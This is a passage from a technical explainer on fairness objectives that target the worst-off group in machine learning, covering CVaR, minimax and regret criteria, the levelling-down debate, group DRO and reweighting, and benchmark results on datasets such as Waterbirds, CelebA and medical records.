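Focusing on the worst group can also raise the error of the other groups. Laguel and colleagues fitted a curve to artificial data from five users, four of whom followed one pattern and the fifth another. Training on the average loss gave an average error of 4.59 for the four similar users and 17.76 for the fifth. Minimising CVaR over the users with α = 0.2 gave 10.87 and 11.46, which reduced the fifth user's error by about a third but more than doubled the average error of the other four. Because the five users were equally weighted,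 α = 0.2 covered only the worst one, so this objective was the same as minimising the largest user loss.

No single correct value of α follows from these arguments. A developer who expects no group's share to more than double could use α = 0.5 with share weights, since this covers every such change. Royset suggests comparing finished classifiers by plotting CVaR against the tail fraction. If one classifier is at least as good at every tail fraction, it will also be at least as good under most other sensible risk measures. The curves for the two classifiers compared earlier, with losses of 0.40 and 0.60 for D, cross at α = 0.9, so only someone who cares almost exclusively about the mean would choose the one that does worse on D.

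### Williamson and Menon's experiments

Williamson and Menon tested the objective on two datasets, each with two groups. The first was synthetic, with two features. The second was Adult, a standard collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the groups. They trained linear classifiers with the squared hinge, a smooth loss, at nine tail fractions from 0.9 down to 0.1. For each setting they split the data at random 100 times, using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing.

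They measured accuracy by the balanced error, which averages the error rates on positive and negative examples, and fairness by the difference between the groups' true positive rates. The objective doesn't target this difference directly, since it uses each group's squared-hinge loss, averaged over positives and negatives together.

The results appear only as plots. As the tail fraction fell, the balanced error rose and the difference between the groups narrowed on both datasets. Plots with other measures of error, including the squared hinge itself, generally showed the same trade-off. Williamson and Menon also compared CVaR with an ordinary support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and with a method by Donini and colleagues (2018) that trains classifiers under a fairness constraint. They describe CVaR as generally competitive with the constrained method, but that comparison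 covers only one of the random divisions.

Laguel and colleagues cite these experiments as showing a good balance between accuracy and fairness. That is a generous reading, since the experiments used linear models on two datasets. Williamson and Menon themselves say more extensive experiments are needed.

Using two groups limits the evidence further. Williamson and Menon's finite-sample objective gives each group a weight of 0.5, so it equals the larger group loss whenever the tail fraction α is 0.5 or less. Five of their nine settings therefore have the same objective. In the other four, CVaR is a fixed weighted average of the two losses, and the weight on the larger loss ranges from 0.56 at α = 0.9 to 0.83 at α = 0.6.

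With two equally weighted groups, every law-invariant coherent measure has this form. Even the mean plus λ times the standard deviation has it when λ is at most 1, and equals CVaR exactly when λ = 1/α − 1. So the experiments show that giving more weight to the worse-off group can narrow a gap, with some drop in accuracy, but they cannot show any advantage of CVaR over other aggregators. Testing for such an advantage would require at least three groups, or two with unequal weights.

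## Whether lowering the worst loss makes performance equal

In Williamson and Menon's experiments, giving more weight to the worse-off group narrowed the gap between two groups. Whether a tail-risk objective can close such a gap depends on which combinations of group losses the available classifiers can achieve. The worse-off group may have a higher irreducible error, the error that remains even with the best possible predictor. Minimising the maximum group loss can then leave the groups far apart, and the only way to equalise their losses is to make predictions worse for the better-served group.

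### A graph of two group losses

Each classifier that a developer could train can be plotted as a point on a graph, with group A's loss on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. Together these points fill a region. Its lower-left edge, the Pareto front, contains the classifiers where one group's loss cannot fall without the other's rising. If the developer can also choose at random between two classifiers for each prediction, every weighted average of their losses is reachable, so the region is convex.

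Classifiers with equal losses lie on the diagonal through the origin. Minimising the average loss means moving a straight line away from the origin until it touches the region. A larger share of data from A makes this line steeper and moves the chosen point closer to the end of the front that is best for A. Minimising the maximum loss means growing a square from the origin, with its far corner on the diagonal, until it touches the region.

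Suppose the front runs from (0.05, 0.35), the best point for A, through (0.15, 0.15) to (0.25, 0.10), the best point for B. The larger of the two losses is lowest at (0.15, 0.15), where the two losses are equal. Minimizing the larger loss gives equal losses whenever B has the higher loss at A's best point and A has the higher loss at B's best point, because the front must then cross the diagonal.

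Now suppose the best point for B is (0.12, 0.30). No classifier gives B a lower loss, but B's loss is still higher than A's. The lowest possible worst-group loss is therefore 0.30, with a gap of 0.18 between the groups. To make the losses equal, the developer has to move to (0.30, 0.30), which more than doubles A's loss and leaves B's unchanged, so an equality constraint can only level down. B may still do better than under average-loss training, but (0.12, 0.30) would give B the same gain without harming A.

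Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, show where B's floor comes from. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the cross-entropy loss of a group is the sum of two terms that are never negative:

group loss = uncertainty about the label given the features + average divergence of the classifier's predictions from the group's true label probabilities.

The first term is the irreducible error, which no choice of group weights can change. It could be higher for B if, for example, doctors order a useful blood test less often for patients in B, so their records contain less information. The second term arises when the same features imply different label probabilities in the two groups and no single classifier is optimal for both. It vanishes for both groups if knowing the group doesn't help predict the label once the features are known, or if the features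 reveal the group. The front then shrinks to a single point, which is off the diagonal if the irreducible errors differ.

Irreducible error depends on which features are available. No training objective can lower B's irreducible error, but ordering the blood test for everyone could.

### Minimax fairness in experiments

A classifier with the same loss for every group cannot be better for any group than a classifier with the lowest possible maximum group loss. The shared loss is also the maximum, so it is at least as high as the lowest possible maximum, and no group's loss is above that lowest maximum under the second classifier. Martinez and colleagues prove this for any number of groups, and also show that if a classifier on the Pareto front has equal losses, it has the lowest maximum.

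In the second example, A's loss can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.30 without changing the maximum. Martinez and colleagues therefore look for the lowest maximum among classifiers on the Pareto front, a criterion they call minimax Pareto fairness. In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), Diana, Gill and colleagues instead choose the classifier with the lowest overall error among those with the lowest maximum. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimises the highest loss, then the second highest, and so on.

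Martinez and colleagues tested their method by predicting from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die. They split the patients by age, ethnicity and outcome into eight groups, which ranged from 0.4 to 57 per cent of the patients. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst group (points) |
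|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Most of the improvement over average-loss training came from sampling the groups equally. The last row shows the effect of adjusting the trained classifier's predictions by group to bring the accuracies closer together. This narrowed the gap by about six points, but the worst group's accuracy did not improve and average accuracy fell by about four points.

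The results are very different when outcome is not part of the group definition. On the Adult census data, grouped into men and women, logistic regression trained on average loss was right for 80.5 per cent of men and 92.3 per cent of women. Minimax Pareto training changed these figures to 81.0 and 91.9 per cent, leaving a gap of about 11 points. A neural network trained the same way had almost the same gap, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict from these features.

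Diana and colleagues find a minimax classifier by training in rounds. In each round, they minimise a weighted average of the group losses, then increase the weights of the groups with the highest losses. For each prediction, the final classifier uses the classifier from a randomly chosen round. With K groups, ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds bring the maximum group loss within ε of the lowest possible value, which is about 10,400 rounds for eight groups and ε = 0.01. This guarantee requires an exact solution in every round, which is possible for linear regression, but minimising a classifier's error rate exactly is generally too hard.

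Diana and colleagues compared the minimax classifier with one that enforces equal error rates, using the COMPAS data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, and the groups were defined by race and by sex. On the training data, the minimax classifier's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to about 0.325, while the equal-error classifier's were all between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group was worse off under equal errors. Diana and colleagues explain that no available model raised only the lower errors. In a second comparison, on bicycle rentals in Seoul with seasons as the groups, enforcing equal errors raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of the worst season and did not lower the error for any other season.

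With more than two groups, a minimax solution often equalises only the highest losses. Diana and colleagues predicted crime rates in US communities, which they grouped by largest racial group. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, and mostly white communities had a slightly lower error.

They also offer a compromise that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error within a cap. On COMPAS, they applied the cap to false positive rates, because a false positive can contribute to someone's wrongful detention. The classifier with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst-affected group. A cap of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and a cap of zero gave 0.44. Minimising the highest false positive rate alone would be pointless, since a classifier that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero in every group.

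### The dispute over levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that enforcing equality between groups often leads to levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first take the Black patients whose "low risk" labels are least certain and relabel them as "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable, while a gap remains. The developers can still close the gap by relabelling some white patients as "low risk". More cancers among white patients then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

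Standard methods for equalizing performance tend to lower the better-served group's performance because an equality constraint doesn't specify the level at which the groups must be equal. Developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. Changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the better-served group loses some correct detections while the other gains some. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level would require changing more certain predictions.

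Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed because the higher rates fell as well as the lower ones rising. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether one group had to lose for the other to gain. They also cite stronger evidence from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most methods for equalising detection rates lowered the average rate for every group. Reporting only the gap between groups hides such losses.

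Philosophers have long debated whether equality is worth having when it benefits nobody. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so they must count a levelled-down outcome as an improvement. Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite as defenders of strict equality in machine learning, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of error. But this is a reason to reduce the higher error rate, since missing more cancers in white patients doesn't give Black patients the detection rate they deserve.

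A more moderate egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, so a levelled-down classifier is better in one respect even if it is usually worse overall. This position supports a penalty on the gap rather than a strict constraint. In the second example on the graph, suppose the groups are equally large and the score is the mean loss plus λ times the gap. Moving from (0.12, 0.30) to (0.30, 0.30) raises the mean by 0.09 and removes a gap of 0.18, so the score improves if λ is above 0.5. Someone who sets λ that high values equality enough to accept the harm to A.

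Equality can also have indirect benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases where groups compete for a limited good. For example, colleges that have spent far more on men's sports may have to cut the men's budget because they can't afford to spend as much on women's. A classifier that selects people for a fixed number of jobs could raise the same issue, because a job given to someone in A is not available to someone in B. Cancer detection is different, since finding one patient's tumour doesn't prevent a doctor from finding another's.

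Levelling down can also serve as a protest. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to everyone. But levelling down can express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure made access equal, but it gave Black residents nothing and showed publicly that the city would rather close its pools than share them.

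An equality requirement might also push developers to collect better data, by preventing them from deploying a classifier with a large gap. This is a serious argument when B's higher loss comes from poor records that the developer could improve. It is weaker for a constraint on training, because a developer can satisfy that by making A's predictions worse. If every group's loss must instead stay below a limit, a developer has to improve predictions for any group above it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose something similar, a minimum acceptable performance for each group.

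There is a statistical case for equality as well. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, consider training data in which a minority is under-represented. They assume that each group's loss is the same in the training data and in the population where the classifier will be used. Suppose average-loss training gives losses of 0.10 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, and an equality constraint gives 0.18 for both. The constraint then lowers the average loss in the population if the majority's true share is below

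(0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 60 per cent.

If the constraint could only bring both losses to 0.29, the majority's share would have to be below 5 per cent for the average to improve. If the constraint doesn't reduce the minority's loss at all, it cannot improve the average in any population. The statistical argument therefore supports equality only where the worse-off group gains from it.

### A large cost for a small gain

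Under a monotone aggregator, harming one group without helping another never improves the score, but one group may lose any amount for another's gain. Suppose a developer must choose between two classifiers, and the best achievable losses are 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B.

| | Loss for A | Loss for B | Maximum loss | Excess for A | Excess for B | Maximum excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
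| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Model 2 has the lower maximum loss, but choosing it more than triples A's loss to reduce B's by 0.01. This isn't levelling down, because B gains, but few people would think the trade-off worthwhile. CVaR with equal group weights is less extreme and ranks model 2 first only at tail fractions below about 0.54.

The excess columns show each group's regret, which is its loss minus its best achievable loss. Minimax regret chooses the classifier whose largest regret is lowest, which here is model 1. On the graph, this method moves the corner of the growing square from the origin to (0.05, 0.30), the point whose coordinates are the two groups' best achievable losses. If the region is convex, a front between two groups always meets the diagonal from this new corner, so minimax regret equalises the groups' regrets, even when it leaves their losses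 far apart.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the advantage of using regret with a simple prediction task. The outcome is always 0.1 in one population, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.04 in the first population and 0.29 in the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Predicting 0.6 therefore has the lower maximum loss, although it is 0.5 away from the mean of the first population and 0.1 away from the mean of the second. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that either prediction achieves in the same population. The largest regret is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.03 for a prediction of 0.3. Random variation in the second population accounts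 for most of the maximum loss, and subtracting the best achievable loss removes it.

They also give an example in which minimax regret does worse. One classifier has losses of 0 and 1 on two populations, another has 0.5 and 0.9, and a third has slightly more than 0.5 on the first population and 0.4 on the second. The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the second classifier has the lowest maximum regret, at 0.5. Choosing the third instead would cut the second population's loss by more than half while barely raising the first's. Its maximum regret is slightly higher because regret on the first population is measured against a loss of 0, which only the first classifier achieves, and that classifier has a loss of 1 on the second population.

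*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead divides each group's reduction from a baseline loss by the largest reduction achievable for that group, and maximises the smallest of these fractions. If both groups start from a loss of 0.50, the fractions are 0.98 for A and 0.90 for B under model 1, and 0.67 and 0.95 under model 2, so this rule also selects model 1. It needs a baseline as well as the best achievable losses.

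### Estimating the best achievable loss

A group's best achievable loss is unknown, so Agarwal and Zhang estimate it by training a separate classifier for each population they want to protect and taking its loss on the training data. This estimate can be much too low for a small group. Suppose B has few examples, a classifier trained only on B fits them perfectly, and the shared classifier has a loss of 0.31 on B. B's best achievable loss is then estimated as zero and its regret as 0.31, even if no classifier could achieve zero loss on new examples from B.

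Using new examples of B creates the opposite problem. The separate classifier may have a loss of 0.36 on them because it was trained on so little data. B's estimated regret would then be −0.05, although true regret cannot be negative. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the error from estimating regret shrinks as the dataset grows, but their bound is proportional to the largest weight any example can receive, which is 100 for a group with 1 per cent of the data.

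If the estimate of B's unavoidable loss is too high, the objective treats some reducible loss as unavoidable, and training no longer targets it. A group with little data or poor features could then lose protection for the same reasons that it needs more. Minimizing the maximum loss avoids this problem, but it can greatly increase A's loss because of errors in B that no classifier could prevent.

### When average-loss training has the same worst-group loss

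Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that minimizing the average loss also minimizes the highest group loss on the training data if two conditions hold. The features must reveal each example's group, and the available classifiers must be flexible enough to apply different rules to different groups. Formally, this flexibility means that if f, g and h are available, so is the classifier that predicts h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x), where h(x) can be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else.

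Suppose a classifier minimises the average loss, but another classifier has a lower loss on group B. The developer could use the second classifier for B and keep the first for everyone else. This would lower B's loss without changing any other group's, so the average would fall, which contradicts the assumption. The first classifier must therefore have the lowest achievable loss for every group. On the graph, the front is a single point, and only levelling down could close a gap between the groups.

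The features need not reveal the group if group membership adds no information about the label beyond what the features contain. The result then holds if average-loss training finds the best prediction for every set of feature values in the dataset. If the features identify only some members of a group, a weaker version of the result guarantees the best achievable loss for those members.

Singh and colleagues tested the result on 36 combinations of datasets and group attributes, mostly from census, health and financial data, using Diana and colleagues' algorithm for minimax training. All the classifiers received the group as a feature. Averaged across the datasets, worst-group accuracy on new data was at most one percentage point lower with average-loss training than with minimax training. This held for all five types of model, including logistic regression, which isn't flexible enough to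 satisfy the second condition. With a measure based on predicted probabilities, they could not establish the same for logistic regression or decision trees.

These tests are weaker evidence for the theorem than they may seem. Averaging over 36 datasets could hide a real benefit on a few of them. Some of the minimax neural networks also had very low accuracy, probably because the training algorithm worked poorly, and this made average-loss training look better by comparison.

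The theorem doesn't apply when the groups depend on the label, because the features don't reveal the label with certainty. It therefore doesn't apply to rare classes or to the groups in the intensive-care experiment, where minimax training raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0 to 72.6 per cent.

Singh and colleagues' theorem also does not cover new data. A large neural network can satisfy it trivially by fitting every training example perfectly. All its group losses are then zero on the training data, but they can still differ widely on new examples. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) derives how many examples average-loss methods need to do well on every group, but it assumes that each group has a classifier that makes no errors, which rules out irreducible error.

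## Training a classifier on its worst groups

The worst groups change as a classifier improves, so training on a tail-risk objective means updating the groups' weights along with the model's parameters. One algorithm does this by adjusting the threshold in the formula for conditional value at risk (CVaR). Another, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), adjusts the weights themselves. Both have convergence guarantees for convex losses. Large neural networks are harder to train this way, because a network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group. In experiments, balancing group sizes has often worked about as well as group DRO.

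### Descent on the model and the threshold

Training can minimise the threshold formula for CVaR by adjusting ρ and the model's parameters together. Each step uses gradients, which give the direction in which a loss rises fastest:

1. Compute every group's loss with the current parameters.
2. Give each group with a loss above ρ a weight equal to its share divided by α, and give the other groups no weight.
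3. Move the parameters a small distance against the weighted sum of the groups' gradients.
4. Raise ρ if the groups above it make up more than a share α of the population, and lower it if they make up less.

The last step follows from the slope of the objective in ρ, which is 1 − s/α, where s is the share of the population in groups with losses above ρ. Suppose α = 0.25 and the four groups, A to D, have losses of 0.10, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.40. At ρ = 0.12, groups B, C and D are above the threshold and make up 40 per cent of the population, so the slope is 1 − 0.40/0.25 = −0.6 and ρ rises. At ρ = 0.20, only C and D are above it, so the slope is 0.4 and ρ falls.

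If the losses stayed fixed, ρ would stay close to B's loss of 0.14, and B would move in and out of the tail. B would be in the tail, with a weight of 1, about 40 per cent of the time, so its average weight would be 0.40, the same as its weight under CVaR.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse this algorithm for CVaR over the losses of individual examples. To come within ε of the lowest possible CVaR, it needs at most on the order of 1/(α²ε²) gradient computations, however large the training set is, so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100. A more elaborate method, which combines estimates from batches of different sizes, needs only about 1/(αε²). Levy and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm that samples examples can improve on this in the worst case. The guarantees require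 a convex loss and limits on the loss, its slope and the range of the parameters.

### Small batches distort the tail

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset at each step is slow, so developers usually estimate the losses from a small random batch. These estimates are noisy, and the CVaR of noisy group losses is too high on average. The errors don't cancel, because an overestimate can push a group into the tail, where its loss counts in full, while an underestimate can drop a group from the calculation. CVaR is a convex function of the group losses, so by Jensen's inequality its average over noisy estimates is at least its value at the average estimate.

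Suppose four groups all have a true error rate of 0.20, and a batch contains five examples from each. The highest of the four error rates in the batch is 0.39 on average. With 100 examples from each group, it is about 0.24. Because of this noise, if one group is only slightly worse than the others, many training steps will put the most weight on a different group that happened to supply difficult examples.

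For CVaR over individual examples, the bias is downward instead. Levy and colleagues prove that the batch estimate is never above the true value on average. In a batch of one, the worst share of the batch is always that single example, so the estimate averages to the ordinary mean loss for any α. Each example's loss is exact, and the error comes from batches that miss the rare high losses. The bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for a batch of n examples, and in their experiments with image classifiers it was negligible at a batch size of 10. Group-level CVaR can also be biased downward when batches leave out small groups.

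### Group DRO and its weights

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, rejected the threshold method for groups because unbiased gradients are difficult to estimate from samples. Their algorithm minimises the largest group loss by keeping a running weight for each group. The weights can start out equal, and each step then works as follows:

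1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × the loss on the example), where η is a small positive number.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters against the example's gradient, over a distance proportional to the group's weight.

A group's weight depends on all its losses so far, so one unlucky draw has little effect on it. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches instead of single examples, and training takes less than 5 per cent longer than training on the average loss.

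In the four-group example, suppose the losses stay fixed, η is 1 and each update uses every group's true loss. After ten updates, the weights of A, B, C and D are 0.03, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.67. After 100, D has nearly all the weight. In real training, D's loss should fall as its weight grows, and once another group has a higher loss, weight starts to shift to that group.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups also requires at least four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all steps. It requires the same kinds of limits on losses, slopes and parameters as the guarantees for CVaR, and it does not cover neural networks.

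With convex losses, training with some fixed set of weights would find the same solution as minimizing the worst-group loss, but a developer would have to solve the worst-group problem to learn those weights. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

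Group DRO can put all the weight on one group, whereas CVaR caps each group's weight at its share divided by α. One extra step therefore turns group DRO into an algorithm for CVaR. After each update, the algorithm lowers any weight above its cap to the cap and scales up the other weights proportionally so that the total is 1 again. If this pushes another weight over its cap, the algorithm repeats this step.

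With equal group weights and α = 0.5, the cap for each of the four groups is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. After ten updates, D's weight is 0.50 instead of 0.67, and the others are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.37. With more updates, C also reaches 0.50, and the weights match those of CVaR. At α = 1, the caps equal the starting weights, so the weights never change. At α = 0.25 or less, the caps have no effect, and the method is ordinary group DRO.

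### When a network fits every training example

A coherent aggregator returns a weighted average of the group losses. If every group's training loss is at most 0.001, then so are the mean, CVaR and the maximum, and choosing between them hardly matters. Many neural networks are large enough to reach training losses this low in every group, yet they can still do badly on new examples from a small group.

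Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of 206,175 sentence pairs.

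Networks trained to convergence on average loss correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training examples in every group. On test data, their worst-group accuracy was only 60.0 per cent on Waterbirds, 41.1 per cent on CelebA and 65.7 per cent on MultiNLI. Group DRO did no better, because average-loss training had already brought the worst group's training loss close to zero.

The results changed with regularisation strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. One method was early stopping, which ends training after a small number of passes through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data in per cent.

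| Dataset | Average loss, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The other method was a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. With it, group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.7 per cent on CelebA, but the penalty did not help on MultiNLI. When a network cannot fit all the training data, the objective determines which groups its errors fall on. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 35.7 per cent for average-loss training and 97.5 per cent for group DRO.

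Sagawa and colleagues summarise the gains in worst-group accuracy as 10 to 40 percentage points. With early stopping, average accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Strong regularisation made average-loss training much worse for the smallest groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, so comparing both objectives under the same regularisation overstates group DRO's advantage. Compared with fully trained average-loss networks, group DRO with early stopping gained 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

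Even a regularised network can overfit a small group. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and the developer chooses the constant C. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 to that of the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and by 1.1 on CelebA. A constant of 4 was too high on Waterbirds because it improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

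### Why reweighting can lead back to the same classifier

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, the weights on training examples don't affect the parameters that training converges to. For example, a linear model with two parameters, both starting at zero, could be trained on one example with features (1, 1) and a target of 2. The parameters (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit the example perfectly. But with the squared loss, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so the two parameters stay equal throughout training and end at (1, 1). A larger weight on the example only makes training get there faster.

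The argument extends to any number of examples whose feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Every training step moves the parameters by a combination of these vectors, and only one reachable point fits all the examples. Training therefore ends at this point if the loss on every example goes to zero, even if the examples' weights change at every step, as they do in group DRO. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss does go to zero if the steps are small and every example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR can violate this condition by giving some groups no weight, but if training still reaches zero loss, it reaches the same solution.

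With cross-entropy, the parameters of a linear model keep growing, but their direction converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest margin to the nearest training examples, again regardless of the weights. For very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted network and the average-loss network become identical as the width increases. With a weak penalty on the parameters, the predictions of the two networks still differ only by an amount of order √ε if the average training loss falls below ε. This agrees with the earlier finding that group DRO needs a penalty strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit.

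These results assume training without early stopping. Very wide networks also behave much like linear models, and practical networks may not. Zhai and colleagues add that, in published comparisons on realistic data, reweighting methods mostly failed to beat average-loss training even with early stopping. Their theory suggests other remedies, such as collecting more examples, starting from a better pre-trained network, or changing the loss to give small groups a wider margin.

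### Balancing the groups instead

A developer can balance the groups by sampling the small ones more often, or by discarding examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. The second method keeps only 224 of 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

Idrissi and colleagues compared both with group DRO on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each five times, and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

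| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling small groups more often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The differences between group DRO and the two balancing methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is an exception because its negation words help a classifier with only a small proportion of the examples. Balancing by sampling gives every group the same total weight, whereas group DRO can give more weight to groups that are harder to fit.

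Average-loss training also did much better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in the 2019 ones, reaching 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds instead of 60.0. Careful selection of settings accounts for much of the improvement. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-loss training and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. A large part of the original gain therefore came from using group labels to choose when to stop and how strongly to regularise.

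Discarding examples is faster than group DRO and depends less on regularization. A pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with discarding, 10.3 with group DRO, and 12 with sampling small groups more often. The theory of Zhai and colleagues may explain why. Discarding most of the majority changes the set of examples to be fitted, and so changes the classifier that fits it, while reweighting leaves the set unchanged.

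### Larger benchmarks and medical data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets by training more than 10,000 models, and named the benchmark SubpopBench. Their main comparison withheld all attribute labels, so group DRO treated each class as a group and minimised the worst-class loss. The evaluation still used worst-group accuracy, which averaged 59.9 per cent across the datasets for average-loss training, 64.5 for group DRO and 64.3 for sampling all classes equally. CVaR over individual examples did worse than average-loss training, at 57.8. The best methods, at about 66 per cent, first trained a network and then retrained only its final part on balanced data.

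The gains depended on why the small groups did badly. Algorithms outperformed average-loss training where an irrelevant attribute predicted the label or where some classes were rare. They helped little where an attribute value was simply uncommon, and not at all where the test data contained attribute values absent from training, because reweighting the training losses can't supply missing examples.

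Four of the datasets are medical. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, classifiers predict whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and on MIMICNotes they predict death from clinical notes. CXRMultisite is another collection of chest X-rays. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Average loss | Class reweighting | Group DRO over classes | Retraining the final part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
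| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

All three alternatives brought large gains on CheXpert, where the smallest group makes up 0.3 per cent of the training data, and none on MIMIC-CXR, where it makes up 2.6 per cent. Group DRO was never more than a point ahead of class reweighting, which uses fixed weights. These comparisons did not test group DRO with patient groups, however, and Yang and colleagues found that attribute labels in the training data can improve its results considerably.

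Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to go with lower precision for the worst class, which the table doesn't show. Precision is the proportion of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. In diagnosis, this trade-off can mean catching more cases in the worst-off group while raising many more false alarms.

Yang and colleagues also saw consistent gains when networks were pre-trained on larger and more varied image collections, which supports the advice to start from a better network.

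Most of these datasets have few groups. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built harder datasets, including SpuCoSun, which has four classes and 16 groups. They trained over 5,000 models and found that all existing methods performed poorly when there were more groups or classes. On SpuCoSun, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3 to 69.9 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.0 to 79.1 per cent. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO had lowered average accuracy by only a few points.

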